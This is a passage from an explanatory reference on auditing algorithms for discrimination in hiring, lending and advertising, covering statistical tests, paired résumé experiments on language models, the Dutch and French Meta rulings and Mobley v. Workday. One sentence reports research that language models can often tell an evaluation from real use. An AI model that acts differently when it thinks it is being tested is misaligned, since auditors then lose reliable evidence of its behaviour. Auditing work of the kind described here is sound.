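The Court of Justice of the European Union has not set a fixed threshold. In *Enderby* (1993), an equal pay case, it left national courts to decide whether the figures covered enough people, whether they reflected a chance or short-term effect, and whether they appeared significant in general. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered a British rule that limited unfair dismissal claims to people with two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap did not look large enough on its face, but said a smaller one could be enough if it persisted over a long period. In the later *CHEZ* case, it did not need a ratio. This approach suits cases with poor data, but a deployer can't know in advance how large a disparity will be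 too large.

### The choice of applicant pool

Every test needs a comparison group, and the choice of group can determine the result. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a suburban district near St. Louis that had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black, in the two school years after Title VII began to apply to public employers. The parties disagreed about where the district's potential teachers came from.

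| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |
| St. Louis County alone | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |

The district wanted to exclude the city because the city's schools aimed for a teaching staff that was 50% Black, which might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The government wanted to include it, and Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent that a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired lived there. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose one of these figures or one in between. Almost any compromise would have helped the government, since the shortfall in Black hires exceeds two standard deviations once the Black share of the labor market reaches about 6.1%, and three once it reaches about 7.7%.

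Even the lower figure could be read in two ways. The majority noted that the shortfall was less than two standard deviations, while Stevens reported a law clerk's calculation that chance would produce a disparity this large only about 5% of the time. Both statements can be true if the clerk counted only shortfalls. Counting equally large surpluses as well raises the probability to about 8%, so the result reaches the usual 5% level only if surpluses are excluded.

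Data on actual applicants would have avoided much of this argument. Justice White, in a separate opinion published with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), had reservations about how little attention the *Hazelwood* majority paid to applicant data. The trial record contained no clear figures on applicants. A modern hiring platform usually logs every applicant, so an auditor with access to the logs should have less need to estimate a labour market.

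But the applicants may be the wrong pool too. An employer that recruits widely among women may attract some who are less qualified, which lowers women's selection rate, while one that discourages women may hear only from the strongest candidates, which raises it. Raghavan and Kim also describe software that searches a platform's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, none of whom has applied. Suppose half the people on the platform are women, but only a quarter of those in the same industry are. Two women among the ten would look low compared with the whole platform but ordinary compared with the industry.

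### Regression and the Apple Card

A lender may answer that men and women received different decisions because their finances differed. Regression tests this explanation by estimating the gap between people who are alike in other recorded ways. A simple version for loan approvals is:

chance of approval = *a* + *b* × (applicant is a woman) + *c* × (income) + *d* × (missed payments) + …

The variables other than sex are called controls. The number *b* is the gap between men and women with the same income, missed payments and so on. If *b* is close to zero, the controls account for the disparity.

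The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card after a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that its issuer, Goldman Sachs, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, though they filed joint tax returns. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and concluded that men and women "with equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes.

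Despite that conclusion, women as a whole may have been offered less credit than men. The department published neither the overall gap nor its list of controls, so outsiders can't tell how much of a disparity the controls accounted for. It did acknowledge that income, assets and credit history often reflect past racial and gender discrimination.

The complaints from married couples show how a control can hide a disparity. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, which could give that spouse a stronger credit history. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a card, and 70% of the men and 40% of the women are named on a mortgage. The bank approves 80% of applicants named on a mortgage and 30% of the rest, whatever their sex.

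| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, named on a mortgage | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, not named on a mortgage | 30% | 30% |
| Approved overall | 65% | 50% |

The overall impact ratio is 0.77, and z is about 6.8, but the estimated gap is exactly zero in a regression that controls for mortgages. If many women are not named on the mortgage only because their husbands handled the paperwork, the control is partly a proxy for sex, and adding it removes the disparity the auditor is looking for. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this "included variable" bias. A larger sample doesn't help, since the estimate would be zero with 400 applicants or 400,000.

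Whether to control for mortgages depends on the claim. If the claim is that the bank looked at applicants' sex and treated women worse, the control is reasonable because it shows whether sex mattered beyond the criteria the bank admits to using. If the claim is that using mortgages as a criterion puts women at an unjustified disadvantage, the control assumes that the disadvantage is justified. The bank may still defend the criterion by showing that people with mortgages repay more reliably, but that is a separate question. An auditor should at least report the gap with and without each suspect control.

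Leaving out too many variables is also a mistake, as with the public mortgage data, which contain no credit scores. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, calls regression a brittle way to show that a decision-maker used a protected characteristic, because the controls may include proxies for it. Its example is a company that makes its gender pay gap disappear by controlling for performance reviews, which doesn't explain why women's reviews were worse. Regression also depends on assumptions about how each variable affects the outcome, so opposing experts in a lawsuit often use similar data and disagree.

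### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates and regressions don't show whether a prediction was correct. Error rates do. The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who did not do what the system predicted:

false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did not reoffend

The false negative rate is the corresponding share of people the system missed among those who did reoffend. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica relied on false positive rates and the developer on calibration. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* gives an example in which an auditing tool called AVOIR validated both sides' claims. The reason both can hold is a formula that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

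false positive rate = [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, but the same share of flagged people reoffends in both groups, their false positive rates can be equal only if their false negative rates differ.

The earlier invented example shows how much error rates may have to differ between groups. The false positive rates were 64% and 10%, though 60% of the people flagged in each group went on to reoffend. To equalise the false positive rates at 10% while keeping the 60% figure, the tool would have to flag so few people in the first group that it missed 85% of the reoffenders there, compared with 40% in the second.

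An auditor has to choose between the measures based on the harm at stake. If courts detain people because of a high-risk label, the false positive rate shows how often the label exposes people who would not have reoffended to detention. Calibration matters to a judge who wants a score to indicate the same risk for every defendant. Neither measure corrects for bad records. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded reoffending will be too high, and a tool that predicts those records accurately may look fairer than it is.

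Error rates also cannot be calculated directly when a decision prevents the outcome from happening, as with rejected job applicants and most defendants in jail. Approving some people regardless of their score would supply the missing outcomes, but *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that such experiments are rare and raise ethical concerns. Error rates work best when the correct answer is known for everyone, as in the face recognition test, where the laboratory knew the volunteers' identities.

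### Later success among those selected

Lenders and employers do learn what happens to the people they accept. The outcome test compares their success:

success rate = selected people who succeed ÷ everyone selected

If women who receive loans repay more often than men who receive them, it does not follow that the lender required more of the women. That inference is appealing because the auditor needs no controls, only each borrower's group and repayment record.

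Suppose that a lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and that it knows these chances exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, with a 95% chance | 100 | 20 |
| Approved, with an 85% chance | 100 | 80 |
| Average repayment rate | 90% | 87% |

The lender holds both groups to the same standard, but group B repays less often because it has fewer very safe borrowers. The outcome test would make the lender appear to favour group B.

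Now suppose the lender discriminates by refusing 60 of the 80 people in group B who have an 85% chance of repaying, while approving everyone in group A with the same chance. Group B's repayment rate rises to 90%, the same as group A's, and the test detects no discrimination. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. It arises because the average repayment rates include people far above the cut-off, whereas discrimination usually affects people near it.

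A more complicated method, the threshold test, tries to estimate the standard applied to each group. It needs more information about applicants and a statistical model of how that information relates to repayment, so its accuracy depends on the model. In hiring, success may be measured by supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate women, even a fair hiring process will appear to have selected too many of them.

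### Subgroups, repeated tests and pooled employers

Disparities can disappear when an auditor examines race and sex separately. Suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants selected | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| White applicants selected | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone selected | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both race and sex, but 0.60 for Black women compared with white women. An audit can find this disparity only if it examines intersectional groups, meaning combinations of characteristics.

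Groups defined by combinations of traits, such as sex and race, are often small, which makes the four-fifths rule especially unreliable. If 14 such groups each had 20 applicants and a true selection rate of 50%, chance alone would typically produce a highest rate of about 69% and a lowest of about 31%, an impact ratio of roughly 0.45. A chi-squared test is a better starting point. It compares the numbers of people selected and rejected in each group with the numbers expected if all the rates were equal, by adding up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected. A large total means that the rates vary more than chance would explain, though it doesn't identify which group is at a disadvantage.

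Running many separate tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a fair system undergoes 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. Continuous monitoring also raises the risk. If an auditor tests all the decisions accumulated so far at ten evenly spaced points, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Auditors who run several tests usually apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For the office job in the first table of this reference, where an employer selected 30% of group A and 18% of group B, z is 2.23, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.55%. That result would be significant if it were the only test, but the auditor also tested the warehouse job, so the corrected level is 2.5% and the result just misses it. This does not mean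 there is no disparity. It would be sensible to collect more office decisions and to choose the main comparisons before seeing the results.

Auditors can get more decisions to test by combining data from several deployers. If ten employers use the same vendor's software and each selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, no single employer's result is significant. Together they select 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, and z rises to 3.0. Only someone with the combined records, most likely the vendor, could see this pattern.

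Pooling applicants across employers can mislead if the employers differ in how many people they hire and who applies. The Mantel–Haenszel method is safer. It calculates the expected number of women selected at each employer, adds up the shortfalls and divides the total by its standard deviation. It also works for different jobs at one employer. In the office and warehouse example, pooling made group B look slightly favoured, but this method finds 8 fewer selections from group B than expected, all in the office. That shortfall is 1.5 standard deviations.

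The combined figure gets the direction of the disparity right, but it understates the disparity in the office because the warehouse treated the groups equally. Opposite disparities could cancel out entirely, for instance if one employer's settings disadvantaged women and another's disadvantaged men. Auditors should therefore report a combined figure only alongside the separate results. It is most informative when the employers used the same version of the software with similar cut-offs.

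### Raghavan and Kim's case against parity as a target

Raghavan and Kim's criticism of the four-fifths rule extends to all tests that compare selection rates, which they call statistical parity tests. These include the z-test and Fisher's test. They worry most about developers who use such tests to design a system. A vendor may test its model, remove the variables that contribute most to the disparity, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The vendor may still not understand why the disparity arose.

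A model can also pass at one cut-off and still favour one group. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and 20 of each pass a screen, but the model ranks all the men above all the women. The impact ratio at the screen is 1.00, yet a recruiter who interviews people in order and stops after filling five jobs may never meet a woman. Some newer software doesn't produce a score, but writes a description of each candidate for a recruiter to read. An auditor can't learn much about whether those descriptions are biased by comparing selection rates.

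Whether a model passes also depends on the data. Since a model's disparities can change from place to place, Raghavan and Kim warn that there may be no useful model that achieves parity in two places at once. A vendor worried about one group could make its model more likely to pass, without changing what happens to real applicants, by adding more well-qualified members of that group to its test data or by using a small dataset so that any gap is less likely to be statistically significant.

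They would require three more measures before deployment, when developers still have data on outcomes:

- **Predictive validity:** how accurately the model predicts the outcome, such as whether an employee stays for two years.
- **Differential validity:** whether it predicts more accurately for some groups than for others.
- **Subgroup calibration:** whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in every group.

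These measures, like tests on a held-out sample, often depend on past ratings that may be biased. Parity tests compare selection rates without using those ratings, so they can still reveal a gap. For this reason, Raghavan and Kim would keep parity tests in litigation as a first check on whether a practice deserves scrutiny.

Raghavan and Kim's argument is strongest against vendors that advertise a good ratio from their own test data. It is weaker against outcome audits, which use real applicants, so the vendor can't pick a convenient sample. Even in those audits, rankings can conceal a disparity, and the choice of pool can create or remove one. Raghavan and Kim would have firms disclose the choices they made in an audit. They would not let firms that passed use the result as a defense against later claims, because that would give firms a reason to choose whatever data let them pass.

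## What can testers and fictitious applicants reveal?

Real applicants differ in many ways besides race or sex, so an outcome audit can show a gap between groups without showing what caused it. A paired test avoids this problem by using invented applicants. A researcher submits two applications that are alike except for one signal of a protected characteristic, such as a name, and records whether the results differ. The person or fictitious profile that applies is called a tester.

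US fair-housing groups have long sent Black and white testers with matching finances to ask about the same flat. Economists adapted the method to job applications. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg got a reply 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. French researchers still run such tests. According to franceinfo's *Les discriminations à l'embauche varient-elles en fonction du poste proposé ?* (2026), they regularly find that employers call back fewer applicants of presumed North African origin.

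### Forms of the test for software

In the simplest version for software, the auditor gives a screening model the same résumé under different names and compares the scores. The auditor can repeat this test thousands of times at little cost and without wasting recruiters' time.

Auditors can use automated accounts to test systems that respond to a person's behaviour online. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues used software to simulate 1,000 web users, half with their gender set to male in Google's ad settings and half to female. All of them visited the same job sites. Google then showed advertisements for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 to the "male" users 1,852 times and to the "female" users 318 times. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or rival bidders caused the difference.

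When researchers use test advertisements, they act as the employer and the platform's real users are the subjects. For example, the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch bought job advertisements on Facebook and Google for the experiment in its *Automated discrimination*.

Users can also donate data by sharing what a platform shows them. The news organisation The Markup paid a panel of US Facebook users to do this, and in 2021 it found that advertisers had targeted some advertisements for financial products by age, against Facebook's rules. Donated data come from accounts with years of real history, which a fake account can't imitate. But donors differ in many ways besides the protected characteristic being studied, so comparing them has the same weakness as an outcome audit.

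### Designing a test of résumé software

To test whether a résumé-screening tool treats Black and White applicants differently, an auditor needs a way to signal race, and most use names. But names also signal class. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found in 2017 that Americans are less likely to recognise a name as Black if well-educated Black mothers tend to choose it. The names that signal race most clearly are therefore often those of poorer families, and a tool that marks down applicants named Jamal may be responding partly to class.

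An applicant rejected because he is called Jamal loses the job whether the tool reacted to his race or to something else the name suggests, such as social class. But the auditor can't assume that the tool would treat a Black applicant called Michael the same way. It helps to use dozens of names per group, to match the Black and White names on the typical education of the mothers who choose them, and to try another signal of race, such as membership of a Black professional association. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which reviews earlier audits, cites evidence that language models also make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

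Including résumés with no name helps to show whether a gap between groups comes from a penalty for one or a bonus for the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared each group's résumés with nameless ones.

Next, the auditor randomises everything else that could affect the result, including which name goes on which résumé and which résumé the tool reads first. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* reports that language models choosing between equally qualified male and female nurses picked "Candidate A" every time, although they gave the two identical suitability scores in 99% of cases. If the man had always been Candidate A, the audit would have wrongly found that the models always discriminated against women.

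The auditor then submits the pairs. These invented results come from 1,000 pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 330 |
| Only the version with the White name passes | 30 |
| Only the version with the Black name passes | 10 |
| Neither passes | 630 |

The tool passes 36% of the White-named résumés and 34% of the Black-named ones. An ordinary two-proportion test, which ignores the pairing, gives a z of 0.94, so the gap looks like chance. But the 960 pairs in which both versions got the same result contain no evidence of a difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 40:

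z = (30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10) = 3.16

A result this extreme would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because each résumé serves as its own comparison. The auditor needs about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this 2-point gap, but would need about 8,900 résumés in each group without pairing.

Some of those 40 pairs may differ only because the tool is inconsistent. A language model can give the same résumé different scores, so the auditor should also submit some pairs of identical résumés, with the same name on both, to see how often the results differ. Randomness alone should affect both names about equally, so the test is based on the excess of 30 over 10.

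*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses this kind of design with 24,024 Black–White pairs for each model. If the two applicants got different results in 4% of pairs, a test of that size would usually detect a gap of 0.4 percentage points between the groups.

With so many pairs, the size of a gap matters more than its statistical significance, but the standard measure of effect size can mislead. Cohen's d divides the difference in average scores by how much scores vary within each group, and researchers often call 0.8 a large effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports some values above 2, but explains that a moderate difference can produce a high d if the model gives nearly the same score every time. If scores vary by only half a point, a one-point gap gives a d of 2, yet it would not change any decisions for an employer whose cut-off is ten points away. The share of applicants whose result changes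 is easier to interpret.

### The 361,000-résumé experiment

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest well-documented experiment of this kind, reported in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the work experience, education and skills at random from real-world data. They gave each résumé a randomly chosen name that signalled race and sex. In a sample this large, qualifications average out between groups even without matched pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then scored every résumé from 0 to 100.

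| Group | Score compared with White men | Chance of reaching 80 compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

The average gap between Black and White candidates was only 0.07 points because the model scored Black men lower than White men but Black women higher than White women. An auditor who compared candidates by race alone would have missed both differences.

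These effects are small. The model usually gave scores in multiples of five, so the penalty for Black men amounts to lowering the scores of about 6 in every 100 of them by five points. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would qualify. With groups of equal size, that implies selection rates of roughly 33% for Black men and 36% for Black women, an impact ratio of about 0.91. The tool would pass the four-fifths rule even though some Black men would lose an interview because of their names.

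VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary of the published version, adds four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower. The researchers estimate that such biases could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the US labour force. This estimate is better read as an illustration than a forecast, because it applies one model's results at one assumed cut-off to a whole country.

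An and colleagues acknowledge that their résumés were simpler and less varied than real ones, that the jobs were all entry-level, and that they tested the model at only one point in time. Their basic prompt included little more than the job title, although adding a real job posting did not change the pattern. Employers can now use much newer models.

The experiment also offers less support for Kim and Eisler's argument about consistency than they suggest. They describe it as 500 rounds of evaluation with stable results. According to the preprint, the researchers drew 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the résumés, and repeated their analysis on the scores they already had. This shows that no small batch of résumés produced the result, but it doesn't show that the model would give the same résumés the same scores a second time.

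### Conflicting results

Other experiments have found different biases, and sometimes none. Researchers at the University of Washington had three language models rank résumés and found that the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. An and colleagues found the opposite gender bias. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured both women and non-White candidates. They suspect, but did not establish, that developers' attempts to correct bias after the initial training caused this.

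Audits of the same model can reach different conclusions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

A newer experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, suggests that test design accounts for part of this disagreement. They published their plan in advance, then tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking a model to rate applicants rather than rank them changed the results about as much as the names did.

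That is a reason to distrust any general statement that language models favour women or disfavour Black men, but it isn't evidence that a particular product is free of discrimination. A vendor's tool uses one model, one set of instructions and either ratings or rankings, and an auditor can test that combination.

### Laboratory models and deployed systems

Most of these experiments tested a model through its developer's interface, with the researchers' own instructions. An employer's software may use the same model differently, for example by removing names first. That would make any effect of names irrelevant, but perhaps not an effect of race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of nine models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after names and other identifying details were removed.

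The recruiter may also change the outcome, but is not a dependable safeguard against a biased score. In another University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Their choices showed little racial bias without its suggestions, but they tended to follow the system when it was biased.

Another problem, peculiar to capable models, is that they may recognise an artificial test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. A few hundred near-identical résumés don't look much like a normal day's applications, but nobody has shown that recognising a test affects résumé scores.

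Testing the live system avoids guessing about its settings, but is harder. An employer's software may flag two nearly identical applications as duplicates, so testers have to vary the wording and spread out the submissions, which loses some of the advantage of pairing. Patrick Kline and colleagues needed about 83,000 fictitious applications to test 108 large US employers. In 2022, they found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Their experiment measured the whole hiring process, so it can't separate the effect of any software from that of the recruiters.

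The best arrangement is probably query access to a copy of the deployed system, with the real instructions and cut-off.

### What a name swap misses

A paired test can prove that a signal changes the result, but it can't detect a disparity that arises because real groups differ in something else the system uses. Suppose a tool passes applicants who live within ten kilometres of the office, and 60% of group A but only 30% of group B do. Changing the name on an application never changes the result, so a paired test finds no discrimination, even though the impact ratio among real applicants is 0.50.

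The plaintiffs who sued SafeRent alleged that its tenant scores were discriminatory because they relied on credit history and left out housing vouchers. Identical applications from a Black and a White tester would not have revealed this problem. An auditor could instead change the credit history and show that it affects the score, but would still need data on real applicants to know how many people in each group it harms.

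An outcome audit can miss discrimination that a paired test would detect. If a tool marks women down but the women who apply are better qualified than the men, the two effects may cancel out and give an impact ratio of 1.00. Paired tests are therefore most useful for claims of disparate treatment, while disparate-impact claims normally need figures for real applicants.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, combines the two approaches by altering the records of real people. The method replaces a person's protected characteristics and close proxies with those of the better-treated group, scores the record again, and flags the decision if the result changes. On census income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would find 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% if reviewers chose by group membership. This comparison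 favors the method because it counts people as harmed only if their result changes under the same swap.

Barach also found that reversing the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio considerably but did not equalise selection rates. The features the method treated as merit, such as education and working hours, were related to race, sex and age. Swapping protected characteristics cannot establish whether an employer may use those features.

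### The complaints over Meta's job advertisements

In Europe, test advertisements have led to findings of discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook advertisements for real jobs in six countries. A lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026) that the vacancies came from the job site Indeed, that the wording and pictures were gender-neutral, and that the results came in after about a week. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the group restricted the audience only to adults who lived in or had recently visited the country, and chose a campaign objective that directs advertisements to the people most likely to click.

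Across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw the advertisement for a mechanic, and women 78.6% of those who saw the one for a preschool teacher, according to the British think tank Ekklesia. In the Netherlands, the audience was 97% female for a receptionist's job and 79% male for a chef's. Both advertisements had the same targeting instructions, so the mix of men and women among Dutch Facebook users can't explain both figures.

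More men than women are qualified mechanics, so part of the skew found with this design might reflect qualifications. The earlier US experiments on Facebook avoided this problem by pairing jobs with similar requirements. Qualifications are a less convincing explanation for receptionists, and Facebook was predicting clicks, not checking who was qualified.

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body. On 18 February 2025 it found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the experiment created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The complainants did not have to show how the algorithm worked. Meta acknowledged that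 gender could be an input to the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The institute rejected the part of the complaint about age, although some age groups had seen the advertisements more than others.

Meta argued during the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. It declined to comment on the decision for Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, but had said in 2023 that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. That statement addresses a different complaint, about targeting by advertisers. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) recounts that ProPublica revealed in 2016 that advertisers could exclude people by race and gender, an option Facebook later removed. Global Witness had not targeted its ads at either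 sex, and Facebook's own system produced the skew.

The Dutch decision is not legally binding, but Dotto reports that experts think a court hearing the case later would have to consider it. The institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. A company with that duty can't defend itself by saying it never measured the disparity.

On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, similarly found indirect discrimination by sex after a complaint by Global Witness and French women's groups. It gave Meta three months to report how it would make job advertisements non-discriminatory. According to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, a Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

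### Fake accounts and the law

Global Witness could run its test as an ordinary paying advertiser. Testers who need fictitious profiles face more legal risk, because most platforms' terms of service forbid such profiles. In the United States, researchers feared that breaking those terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access.

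In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that they could use fake jobseekers and fake vacancies to test whether hiring sites discriminate. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the act's ban on unauthorised access. Since this meant the planned research was not a crime, the judge dismissed the case as moot. The ruling did not bind other courts.

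The Supreme Court narrowed the act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not those who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. This helps testers, but the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

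A 2022 Justice Department policy tells federal prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone created fictional accounts that the terms of a hiring, housing or rental website prohibit. However, the policy doesn't bind private companies, and the department can change it.

A company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal court in California found that the data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by using contractors who created fake accounts. Platforms may object even when volunteers donate the data. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting advertisements from volunteers. The same year, AlgorithmWatch ended a similar project on Instagram after what it described as a threat from Facebook.

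EU law gives researchers somewhat more protection. The preamble to a 2013 directive on attacks against computer systems states that breaking terms of service should not be enough on its own for criminal liability. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, use publicly accessible data on very large platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the platform's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently.

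A right to collect public data does not include a right to open fake accounts. Testers who use an employer's own application portal depend on national law. France's criminal code is unusually clear that discrimination is an offence even if the victim applied only to expose it.

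## How does a claimant tie the disparity to an algorithm and answer its justification?

In a US disparate-impact claim, the claimant must show that the algorithm caused the measured disparity, and may then have to answer the employer's argument that the algorithm picks better workers. *Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched such case in hiring. As of December 2026, no court had found that Workday's software discriminates, and the case had not reached the question of justification.

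Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used its platform, and others have since joined him. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which would lead it to favour people who resemble the current staff. Workday disputes this.

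Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in San Francisco, rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Workday also denies these, saying in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology looks "only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that its tools make no hiring decisions. As *Griggs* established, ignoring protected traits is no defence to disparate impact. Workday's second argument is more serious, and much of the lawsuit so far has been about it.

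### When a vendor is liable

Federal employment discrimination laws bind employers, employment agencies and unions, but don't mention software companies. Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. The judge dismissed that claim in January 2024 because Mobley had not alleged enough facts to support it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley then argued that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. The judge accepted this theory that July, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

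The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes the judge's reasoning that employers can't escape liability by delegating their traditional functions, such as hiring. Workday's customers had allegedly delegated rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview.

According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the judge asked the parties before a hearing whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employers would have no discriminatory intent if they didn't know the software did this, and the law would not cover the vendor unless it counted as an employer or an agent.

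On the agency theory, Workday is liable only if its software takes part in the decision, for example by recommending some candidates over others. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the judge reasoned that a tool that only applies the employer's own criteria is like a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the oldest, the company that made the spreadsheet is not responsible.

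A federal judge in Connecticut ruled less favorably for claimants in a housing case. The tenant-screening company CoreLogic had supplied a report that led a landlord to turn away a disabled man over an old shoplifting charge. In 2023, after a trial, the judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic because the landlord made the housing decision. The claimants appealed. The two rulings concern different statutes and software, but both give vendors an incentive to let customers choose the settings and to say so in the contract.

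California law gives claimants another route. In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on *Raines* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in activities the act regulates. The claimants therefore don't have to prove that each of Workday's customers broke the law. She also held that people outside California can use the act, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. That could matter in other cases, since many technology companies have their headquarters in California.

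The same ruling allowed a disability claim to proceed. Jill Hughes, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that hiring tools can pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. The judge decided only that Hughes had permission to add these allegations to her complaint, though news reports presented this as a ruling on proxies. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

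If the proxy claim reaches trial, Hughes may need less statistical evidence than Mobley does for race. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability", as well as criteria that disadvantage disabled people as a class. An expert could submit the same résumé with and without a nine-month gap and show that the gap lowers the result. The employer would then have to justify counting the gap.

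### One practice or thousands of decisions

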